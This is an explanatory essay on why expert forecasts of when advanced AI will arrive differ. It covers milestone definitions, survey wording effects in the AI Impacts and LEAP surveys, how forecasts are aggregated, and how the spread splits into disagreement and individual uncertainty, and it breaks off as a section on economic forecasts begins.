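# Why Expert Forecasts of AI Timelines Differ

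## What an AI timeline forecast says, and what it means for forecasts to spread

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or effect, such as matching people at most intellectual work. Some forecasters give a single year, while more careful ones give probabilities over many years. AI researchers, economists, company executives and people who forecast as a hobby all publish timelines, and their dates run from next year to the next century. The dates vary partly because forecasters disagree about AI itself, and partly because they are answering different questions or because each of them is very unsure.

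### Two forecasts from 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. TED-AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work.

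A far later date appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a survey of a standing expert panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. (A footnote to the same post words the threshold differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost.)

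So 2027 against 2050, which looks like a disagreement of 23 years. It is hard to say how much of one it really is.

The forecasts cover different events and rest on different conditions. A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company, at any price, before any customer sees it, whereas LEAP's AGI has to be on sale under a cost cap. Strictly speaking, the LEAP panellists were forecasting their colleagues' verdict on that AGI. Lifland and his co-authors set deliberate slowdowns aside, while the 2050 date is a median only for worlds in which AGI arrives this century. Removing that condition pushes the date back. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, the implied chance by 2050 is half of that, or 40%, and it reaches 50% somewhere in the later 2050s. This arithmetic is rough, since medians of separate answers need not fit together into any one person's view.

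The two forecasts were also made half a year apart. In between, METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues say that report was the biggest single reason they changed their view. Before the report, the most bullish of them had put a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

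Even so, differences in wording probably leave much of the gap unexplained. By the same arithmetic, LEAP's median expert gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, compared with 35–65% before 2028 for a system that is, if anything, more skilled.

The blogger thezvi offers a cleaner comparison in *Quickly, There's No Time*, which considered the same milestone, year and METR report about a week later. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. The two forecasts therefore disagree in the strict sense, though only slightly.

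### What has to arrive

Four terms recur in timelines, and people often treat them as interchangeable.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces this definition to the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky in 2016. Language models mostly drafted the review's prose, and its human authors checked it. Forecasters often define transformative AI in measurable terms, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive labour.

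AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but the exact definition differs by source, so a forecast date for AGI means little without one. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. Sarma and colleagues describe another definition, which uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems across ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

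Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers about two similar-sounding milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 50% date in the latest survey was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. An older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom set a much lower bar for HLMI, requiring only that machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

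The labels refer to different kinds of target. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is widely used in products and workplaces; and when it measurably affects things like productivity and jobs. TED-AI is a target of the first kind. FAOL is too as the surveys word it, because it concerns what people could build, although the RAND review treats it as also requiring deployment. LEAP's AGI falls between the first and second kinds because it includes conditions on price and availability. Transformative AI is a target of the third kind.

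How much this matters depends on how long the stages take. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector only two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right if AI's effects take as long as electricity's did, but probably not if AI spreads as fast as ChatGPT did.

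Ranking the definitions from easy to hard and adjusting everyone's dates accordingly doesn't work, because a single definition can be too strict in one respect and too loose in another. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses an AGI definition with both problems, from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind, so AI might do remote office jobs well before meeting it. But it leaves out the ability to pursue long projects, so AI might meet it and still be unable to do most of those jobs.

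Forecasters would disagree even with perfect definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different timelines.

### A forecast is a curve

Fix one event and call its unknown date *T*. A full forecast gives, for every year *t*, the probability that the event has happened by then:

F(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*)

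An AI timeline forecast is a cumulative probability curve, so it can rise or stay level over time but never fall. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, and the 10% date is the year in which it crosses 10%. When someone says "my timeline is 2040", they usually mean the median, but sometimes the single most likely year, which for AI tends to be earlier than the median.

Three invented forecasters show what a median leaves out.

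| | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2035 | 2040 | 2048 |
| Ben | 2029 | 2040 | 2110 |
| Carla | 2032 | none | none |

Ana and Ben have the same median forecast for when AGI will arrive, but Ben is much less certain about the date. Reporting only their medians would hide this difference. Ana thinks AGI is unlikely before 2035 and very likely by 2060. Ben gives a 10% chance that it arrives by 2029 and a 10% chance that it still hasn't arrived by 2110. Ben's forecast is more worrying for anyone making plans for 2030, because he gives AGI a higher chance of arriving by then.

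Carla gives a 55% chance that AGI never arrives. Her cumulative probability of AGI levels off at 45%, so her forecast has no median date. Her 10% date is still earlier than Ana's, so she isn't a sceptic about the near term. If she gave "never" a 30% chance instead, her forecast would have a median but still no 90% date.

A table entry such as "after 2100" can mean either that a forecast's median is very late or that it has no median. When the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed timelines in about 2022, three of the five explicit models had medians later than 2100, one of them later than the year 3000.

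Most timelines are also lopsided, because AI can't arrive earlier than now but can arrive arbitrarily late. Epoch AI, which fitted curves where a source gave only a few points, listed the Metaculus forecast of October 2022 as 10% by 2025, 50% by 2039 and 90% by 2193. The 10% date is 14 years before the 50% date, and the 90% date is 154 years after it.

Because timelines are lopsided, it is safer to measure their width by the distance between percentiles than by the standard deviation, the usual measure of typical distance from the average. Suppose a forecast has ten equally likely dates: 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036, 2038, 2042, 2045, 2050, 2060 and 2100. Their standard deviation is about 20 years. If the last date moves from 2100 to 2500, the forecast for the next half-century stays the same, and the middle half of the dates still runs from 2034 to 2050. But the standard deviation rises to 138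 years, the average moves to 2087, and one standard deviation below the average falls in the late 1940s. For someone like Carla, who gives some probability to "never", the standard deviation is undefined.

### Spread, disagreement and uncertainty

Spread, or dispersion, is how far apart a group's forecasts are. A group's pooled forecasts can look wide for two different reasons, and the original ten dates are an example of both.

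If ten experts are each certain of a different one of ten dates, their average forecast gives each date a 10% chance. The average is the same if every expert gives each date a 10% chance. In the first case, all the variation is between the experts, which I will call *disagreement*, and at least nine of them are wrong. In the second case, the variation is all within each expert's own distribution, and I will call this *uncertainty*. A good argument might change a lot in the first group, but the experts in the second group already agree, so they would learn nothing from hearing one another's dates.

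Forecasts from real groups vary both because people disagree and because each person is uncertain. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that disagreement and uncertainty each made up roughly half of the total variation across LEAP's questions, which go well beyond the date of AGI. This split uses variance, the square of the standard deviation, because variance, unlike a percentile range, divides exactly into a part between people and a part within them.

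In published figures, it is easy to confuse a forecaster's own uncertainty with disagreement between forecasters. Assuming AGI arrives this century, LEAP's experts give a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. The 26 years between those dates are most naturally read as a typical panellist's uncertainty, and they don't measure how much the panellists disagree.

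### Models of AI and models of forecasters

The word "model" also has two meanings in this subject, and confusing them would wreck most of the argument.

A forecasting model is an explicit account of AI progress that turns inputs into a date or a probability. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2027 forecast above, published a very small one in August 2026. It predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One author's inputs were that AI currently makes those engineers twice as fast, that the gain over working unaided doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. With a doubling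 time of three and a half months, which the group derives from staff surveys at Anthropic, the date is late 2027.

Forecasters usually adjust a model's output before publishing it. Brendan Halstead, another co-author, found that the group's full model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He thought this was too confident, partly because of unknown factors outside the model, and lowered his forecast to 60%.

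Many forecasting models start from a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On 8 May 2026, METR put the 80% time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about four times in five on software tasks that take an expert that long. LEAP's median expert expected the figure to reach eight hours by 2030, two decades before the same panel's date for AGI. These two forecasts can be consistent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks (standardised tests of AI) if they doubt that benchmarks track progress towards HLMI.

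An expectations model is an economist's model of how people form and revise forecasts. It uses what people have observed and how accurate their earlier forecasts were to predict what they will forecast next. For example, a hypothetical model for AI might assume that some people extend the latest trend line, others always answer "twenty years from now", and people in both groups gradually switch to whichever method has recently had smaller errors. Both methods are forecasting rules. A forecasting rule is any procedure, formal or informal, for getting from past observations to a forecast, so a forecasting model that someone reruns every quarter is also one.

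Either kind of model can be wrong when the other is right. An expectations model might describe AI forecasters perfectly even if they are all wrong about AI, and nobody has to believe a forecasting model for it to be right.

A good forecasting record doesn't settle which rule to use for AGI, either. Superforecasters are people who did best in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which they judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. But 300 days is less than a year, whereas the superforecasters who answered LEAP's survey gave a median of 2047 for AGI.

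Three questions about AI timelines need separate answers. When people forecast the same event, how much of the spread comes from using different forecasting models? When a forecasting rule proves wrong, do its users abandon it, adjust an input or carry on as before? Given the record that AI forecasters have had, would an economist's expectations model produce a spread as wide as the real one, with a similar mix of disagreement and uncertainty? Whether forecasters switch rules is especially hard to test because most AGI forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived. For now, the test has to use errors in forecasts of nearer targets, such as next year's time horizon.

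## How widely surveyed experts differ, and how much the wording matters

The 50% dates given earlier, 2042 for every task (HLMI) and 2098 for every occupation (FAOL), come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest round of AI Impacts' survey. AI Impacts assigns people to most of its questions at random, so those who answered about tasks should hold about the same views as those who answered about occupations. The 56-year gap between the dates therefore comes almost entirely from how AI Impacts asked the question. It is more than double the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts compared earlier.

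Researchers do disagree as well, and widely, when they answer exactly the same question.

### How AI Impacts runs the survey

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10%, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

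AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the survey method, mostly for the 2023 round, when 15% of the people contacted took part. AI Impacts writes to each researcher individually, pays respondents and sends many reminders. Before launch, it watches test respondents fill in the survey and explain how they interpret each question. Most questions go to a random 5–50% of respondents, so the survey can include more questions and different wordings of the same one. People who see a question nearly always answer it (96% on average in 2023). The whole survey takes about 15 minutes, so respondents have little time to think about each forecast.

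### What researchers answered in 2023

The 2023 round is still the best place to see individual answers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported its main results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Adamczewski (2024) set out the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

AI Impacts gave half the respondents a probability and asked them how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely.

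| Years until the chance reaches... | 15th percentile answer | Median answer | 85th percentile answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| HLMI, 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| HLMI, 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| FAOL, 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| FAOL, 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| FAOL, 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 |

In the 50% row for HLMI, the middle 70% of answers run from 7 to 50 years, or from 2030 to 2073, even though respondents answered about the same event, with the same wording, in the same month. For FAOL, the range is 2043 to 2223. Even researchers who agree that a milestone is a long way off can differ by a century on when it will arrive.

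The table leaves out the means because they are useless. The mean time until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years because a few people gave enormous numbers. For HLMI, the mean was 1,310 years, compared with a median of 20.

AI Impacts gave the other half of the respondents a number of years and asked for the probability that the milestone would arrive within that time. The averages of these answers are informative.

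| Chance within... | 15th percentile answer | Median answer | 85th percentile answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% | 18.3% |
| HLMI, 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% | 34.7% |
| HLMI, 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% | 54.6% |
| FAOL, 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% | 6.0% |
| FAOL, 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% | 12.3% |
| FAOL, 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% | 24.7% |

About one in seven researchers thought HLMI within 40 years was at least 95% likely, and about as many thought it was at most 10% likely.

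Researchers are more sharply split on FAOL. Adamczewski took the curve fitted to each respondent's answers and read off the probability it gave for particular years. For 2040 and 2060, the large majority of these probabilities are very low and a few are high. For 2080 and 2100, they form two big clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. For 2500, a majority of researchers are close to certain that FAOL will have happened, but a sizeable minority still aren't. The probabilities for HLMI also rise from low to high in later years, but opinion is never as sharply divided.

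The two clusters may reflect two schools of thought, but they could also arise without them. Suppose that researchers' median dates were spread smoothly from 2040 to 2200, and that each person's probability curve rose from near 0% to near 100% within twenty years. Most researchers' probabilities for 2100 would then be near 0% or near 100%, forming two clusters even though the median dates had no gap in the middle.

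The clusters show that a group's average forecast can match almost nobody's view. The average probability of FAOL by 2100 is a little under 50%, but many respondents are nearly sure either that it will happen by then or that it won't.

The wording of the question probably contributes to the clusters too. About 85% of the people who gave probabilities put the chance of FAOL within 50 years at 60% or less. Few of them can have been near 100% for 2080, only seven years later, so the cluster of high estimates for 2080 probably consists mostly of people who gave years.

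### Asking for years and asking for probabilities

Anyone with a settled view of when HLMI will arrive should be able to answer either version of the question, because both answers are points on the same cumulative probability curve. Respondents give either the probability of HLMI within a set period, such as 20 years, or the year by which they think it has a 50% chance of arriving. If someone's 50% date is 20 years away, their probability of HLMI within 20 years must also be 50%.

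As a group, the 2023 respondents predicted HLMI later when asked for probabilities than when asked for years. The median respondent asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave only a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years, and didn't reach 50% until 40 years.

The same thing happens with narrower milestones, such as when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. Among people who gave probabilities, the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2043. That forecast was at the 85th percentile among people who gave years, so an ordinary view in the first group would have looked unusually sceptical in the second. For a 90% chance, the median forecast among people who gave probabilities was 2073, much later than even the 85th percentile answer among people who gave years.

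Chance can't explain this difference between the two halves' answers, since AI Impacts has found it in survey after survey. The respondents were split at random, so the halves can't simply have held different opinions. Both halves also read the same definition of HLMI, so they can't have meant different things by it.

Nobody seems to have established the cause. One guess is that the numbers in the question give people a scale. Someone who sees "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may feel that their answers should start low and rise, while someone who has to supply the years may start from a familiar round number like 20. If this is right, the answers partly reflect the format of the question.

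### Tasks and occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks has the larger effect. In 2023 the headline 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. In the December 2024 round, the gap narrowed to 56 years. In the 2016 survey, the first in the series, the HLMI date was 45 years away, while the median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 100 years (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

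Any gap in this direction is odd. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task. If unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. FAOL ought to arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or sooner, since people also do many tasks that aren't part of any occupation. Grace and her co-authors noticed this and couldn't fully explain it.

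In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks what the respondents could be picturing. Taken literally, the two dates describe a world in which AI does everything better than people, including AI research, for several generations and still can't take over every job. The complaint is fair, but it may not apply to any single respondent, because different people gave the two dates. The survey shows that researchers drawn from the same pool give answers that one person couldn't sensibly hold together.

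The HLMI and FAOL forecasts may differ for innocent reasons. In both definitions, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, but the word "occupation" might still make them think of licences, customers and trade unions. AI Impacts also tells people who answer about HLMI, but not those who answer about FAOL, to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents also work through a series of specific occupations before they reach the FAOL question. Someone who has just imagined a robot surgeon may well find it harder to believe in the automation of everything than someone who reads "every task" without first considering specific jobs.

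These explanations help explain why the answers differ, but they do little to support the idea that respondents are consulting a model of AI progress. If a researcher had worked out a date from, say, how fast AI abilities grow and how much is left to automate, thinking about surgeons for a minute shouldn't move it by half a century. Many respondents probably build an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

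The effect of asking for years or probabilities is clearer evidence for this, because different readings of the milestone can't explain it. Most respondents also aren't specialists in the subject. Only 10.3% told AI Impacts that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. That isn't quite the same topic as timelines, but it is close enough to suggest that few had a worked-out forecast ready.

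If a person's answer would change with the phrasing of the question, it might also change from one day to the next, and some of the distance between 7 years and 50 would then be noise. Measuring how much would require asking the same people more than once. Such instability would partly support a purist position Adamczewski mentions, that it is wrong to say experts disagree about these dates because their opinions are undefined or unstable. That position goes too far for the sample as a whole, because some respondents surely do have stable views, though this kind of survey can't show which ones.

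The wording also affects which forecast other people hear about. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six reported only HLMI, and one reported both. The sample is small, but a reader of that literature would think AI researchers expect full automation around 2047, without learning that the same survey gave 2116 for FAOL.

### Turning thousands of answers into one date

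The years 2047 and 2116 are calculated from the survey answers, and are not dates that a typical respondent wrote down. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, and reports as its headline date the year in which that mean crosses 50%.

Taking the median probability for each year, instead of the mean, is just as defensible and gives different results. In the raw probabilities above, the mean answer for FAOL within 20 years was 12.3% and the median was 2%. Someone could truthfully report that researchers give it about a one-in-eight chance or a one-in-fifty chance. The mean is higher because a minority gave high probabilities, which hardly affect the median. Far enough into the future, this reverses. Most people's answers are then near 100%, and the sceptics' lower answers pull the mean below the median.

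A median curve therefore starts lower, ends higher and climbs faster in between, which makes the group look more certain. Comparing the published method's curves with Adamczewski's preferred curve, which also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, shows the size of this effect.

| Curve for 2023 | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
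| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His version of the published method gives 2110 for FAOL, where the paper has 2116.)

The combined curve reaches 80% in 2103, seven years earlier than the mean curve for HLMI alone, even though half the combined curve's weight comes from answers about occupations, which give much later dates. The gap between the 20% and 80% dates is 55 years on the combined curve, 79 on the HLMI curve and 792 on the FAOL curve. These differences do not require any respondent to have changed their mind.

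Whether to use the mean or the median depends on what the reader wants to know. A planner who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because it reflects the minority's warnings and doubts. The median better describes the person in the middle. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is an improvement. He chose it for convenience, because taking the median of the probabilities for each year gives the same curve as taking the median of the years for each probability.

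Other ways of combining forecasts work poorly with this data. The geometric mean of odds, for instance, is much more sensitive to extreme forecasts than the ordinary mean. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.0%. But many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the group's figure zero whatever the others answered.

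By comparison, the choice of curve fitted to each person's answers hardly matters. AI Impacts used gamma curves, which have two adjustable numbers and so generally can't match all three of a person's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that match all three answers exactly, the group result stayed almost the same.

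He is far more confident that the charts should show the range of opinion alongside the group curve. In his combined version, the middle half of researchers gave probabilities anywhere from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. The 95% band around the average in the published charts shows how precisely the survey estimates that average, not how much researchers disagree. The band is narrow because the survey had thousands of respondents. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

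### A panel with a stricter definition

The Forecasting Research Institute chose the members of LEAP, its expert panel, and asks them new questions over time. They include computer scientists, staff at AI companies, economists and policy specialists. The institute has also put questions to superforecasters and the public.

LEAP's definition of AGI is much more specific than "every task" because it states a standard of skill and a limit on cost. This detail matters because people use the word AGI so loosely. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said that AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. It was small, and I wouldn't put much weight on the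 percentages, but if about one in five respondents think AGI already exists, their disagreement with the rest probably isn't mainly about the future.

LEAP's median dates for AGI, which assume it arrives this century, are much later, at 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. They are also hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey. LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and may cost more than a human, while HLMI must do every task more cheaply than humans, so LEAP's AGI should come first. But the LEAP experts' date is eight years after the survey's 2042 date for HLMI, and it is later still without that assumption.

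Part of the explanation may be that LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale and convinces most of the panel. The method of averaging may matter too: 2042 comes from a survey that has traditionally averaged everyone's probabilities, while LEAP reports the median expert. The two surveys also asked different people. It would be rash to single out one of these explanations, because AI Impacts can shift its own respondents' answers by decades by asking about the same event differently.

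LEAP has also had trouble with wording. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked experts what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The institute first reported the average answers as the probability of each scenario. After critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability, it reworded the result as the share of panellists that experts expected to choose each scenario.

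Two invented panellists illustrate the difference. Dana is certain that progress will be moderate, but she expects 20% of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Emil thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise he expects nobody to. Both answer 20%, so the average of their answers doesn't show that Dana gives the rapid scenario no chance while Emil gives it one in five.

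The AGI question avoids this problem because panellists estimate the probability that most of the panel will agree. They still have to guess how their colleagues will judge an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

### Who ends up in each group

Only 10% or 15% of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to responded. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that people who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently. AI Impacts replies that low response rates are normal for surveys this large, and that its invitation doesn't mention risk. It also found that respondents who had barely thought about the social impacts of advanced AI gave the same median chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, as everyone else.

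That is decent evidence about extinction, but it applies only partly to dates. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress", so a researcher who finds talk of human-level AI silly could easily have deleted the invitation.

Suppose the true median in 2023 for a 50% chance of HLMI was 50 years, instead of the 20 years that respondents gave. Only about 15% of respondents gave an answer longer than 50 years. Among the 85% of researchers who didn't respond, the share would have to be about 56%, nearly four times as high. This is possible, but it would be a remarkable difference between people who do and don't answer a paid survey. Asking for probabilities instead of years moved the median from 20 to 40 years without any such difference.

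Most of the biases that AI Impacts can identify would make its survey's forecasts later. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI earlier, but were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants. However, Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can do, which would make the forecasts earlier.

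Company staff seem to see things differently from academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI could speed up its own development explosively. Because the sample was small and the interviewers picked people for their prominence, the study can show that a divide exists, but not how many years apart the two groups' forecasts are.

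Comparing the forecasts of company staff and academics also can't show why they differ. Staff at the leading companies see unreleased systems before anyone else, which is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously. But people who expect AGI soon have more reason to join those companies, where they work among people who agree with them and may hold shares whose value depends on AGI arriving soon. Selection also affects the academic group, since researchers who become convinced that the important work is happening in industry tend to leave academia.

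Adding the missing company staff would shift a survey's median less than one might expect, though. If AI Impacts added enough of them to increase its sample by 10%, and they all gave earlier dates than the current median, the new median would be the current 45th percentile. The addition would affect the early end of the range much more.

Economists' timelines are harder to determine. The AI Impacts survey includes almost no economists because it invites people who publish at AI venues, and LEAP's headline median combines economists' forecasts with technologists', so neither 2042 nor 2050 can be taken as the economists' date. Comparing the groups would also require asking everyone about the same target, since an economist who hears "AGI" may think first about output and wages.

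Superforecasters are selected for their record in forecasting tournaments, so they have less of a career stake in AI than academics or company staff. Yet their forecasts differ from those of LEAP's experts by only three years. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because superforecasters with no expertise in AI presumably read what the experts write and may rely on it.

The differences are larger outside these groups. Portfolio notes that the public expected less progress than LEAP's experts in 71% of forecasts, and that the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI companies. Among people who follow AI closely but don't run a company, the group someone belongs to is a poor guide to the date they give. LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster gave dates three years apart. In the 2023 survey, the 15th and 85th percentile answers to the same question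 about HLMI were 43 years apart, even though the respondents had all published at the same few venues.

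## Separating disagreement between experts from each expert's uncertainty

Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey differed by decades on when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing, but that range doesn't show how unsure each researcher was. If most of them thought their own date could easily be forty years off, a forty-year gap between two researchers would be little evidence that they disagreed.

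### The law of total variance

Suppose someone picks an expert *I* at random from a group and then draws a date *T* from that expert's distribution. The law of total variance splits the variance of *T* exactly in two, with E standing for an average:

Var(*T*) = E[Var(*T* | *I*)] + Var(E[*T* | *I*])

The term E[Var(*T* | *I*)] is the average variance of the experts' individual forecasts, and it measures their uncertainty. The term Var(E[*T* | *I*]) is the variance of their mean dates, and it measures their disagreement.

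In a hypothetical example with two equally weighted experts, one forecast has a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of 4 years, and the other has a mean of 2052 and a standard deviation of 12 years. Their variances are 16 and 144, which average 80. Each mean is 10 years from the midpoint, 2042, so the variance of the means is 100. The combined forecast's variance is the sum of these, 180, and disagreement between the experts accounts for 56% of it.

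That percentage can change even if neither expert changes their mean date. If the late expert's standard deviation rises from 12 years to 20, the average variance rises to 208 and disagreement falls to 32% of the total. Their mean dates are still 20 years apart, so a small share for disagreement doesn't mean the experts nearly agree.

The method fails when an expert gives some probability to "never", because that expert's distribution has no mean date and no variance. Replacing "never" with a distant year doesn't help, because the result then depends on an arbitrary year chosen by the analyst. Suppose the late expert, with the original standard deviation of 12, now gives "never" a 10% chance. Disagreement makes up 22% of the total if the analyst treats "never" as 2200, but 8% if the analyst treats it as 3000. Still later years push the figure towards 5%.

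Using each expert's probability that AI arrives by a fixed year preserves disagreement about whether it will arrive at all, which an analyst would lose by considering only the worlds in which it does. By a given year, AI has either arrived or not, so an expert who gives its arrival a probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If an expert thinks AI may never arrive, *p* stays below 100% however late the year.

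For example, two researchers at the edges of the middle half of Adamczewski's combined survey results give probabilities of 1% and 60% for 2048. The variances of their individual forecasts average 0.125, and the variance between their probabilities is 0.087, so disagreement makes up 41% of the total variance. For 2103, they give 25% and 100%, and disagreement makes up 60%. Two researchers can't represent thousands, but the same calculation would work on the whole survey.

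### Why LEAP's split is about even

LEAP's near-even split, 49% uncertainty and 51% disagreement, comes from questions about quantities in fixed years, such as the percentage of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2030. It doesn't include forecasts of the date of AGI, so the calculation didn't have to handle answers of "never."

Panellists gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for each quantity. Murphy and colleagues then found the smooth curve whose percentiles came closest to those numbers. They used a beta curve for quantities with both a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages, and a gamma curve for quantities with only one limit. They mixed everyone's curves and applied the law of total variance to the mixture.

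The panellists gave no numbers below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, so the fitted curve determines how half of each panellist's probability is spread. Variance is especially sensitive to these outer regions because it squares distances from the mean, so "about half" is a safer estimate than 49%.

The even split is visible in the answers to one LEAP question, which asked what percentage of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. A typical expert's own 25th to 75th percentile range ran from 10% to 43%. The middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 10% to 50%. The two ranges were similar, and disagreement between experts made up 52% of the variance.

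The share of variance due to disagreement doesn't clearly grow with the forecast horizon. For the drug question, it was 59% for both 2027 and 2030 but 52% for 2040. For driverless trips, it was 47% for both 2027 and 2030. Two questions are too few to establish a rule. The share also depends on who answers. Among the public, disagreement made up 66% of the variance in forecasts of driverless trips for 2030.

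### Splitting economic forecasts into four parts

Anyone who defines transformative AI by its effect on growth has to forecast both how capable AI will become and what those capabilities will do to the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether experts disagree more about AI's capabilities or about their economic effects.

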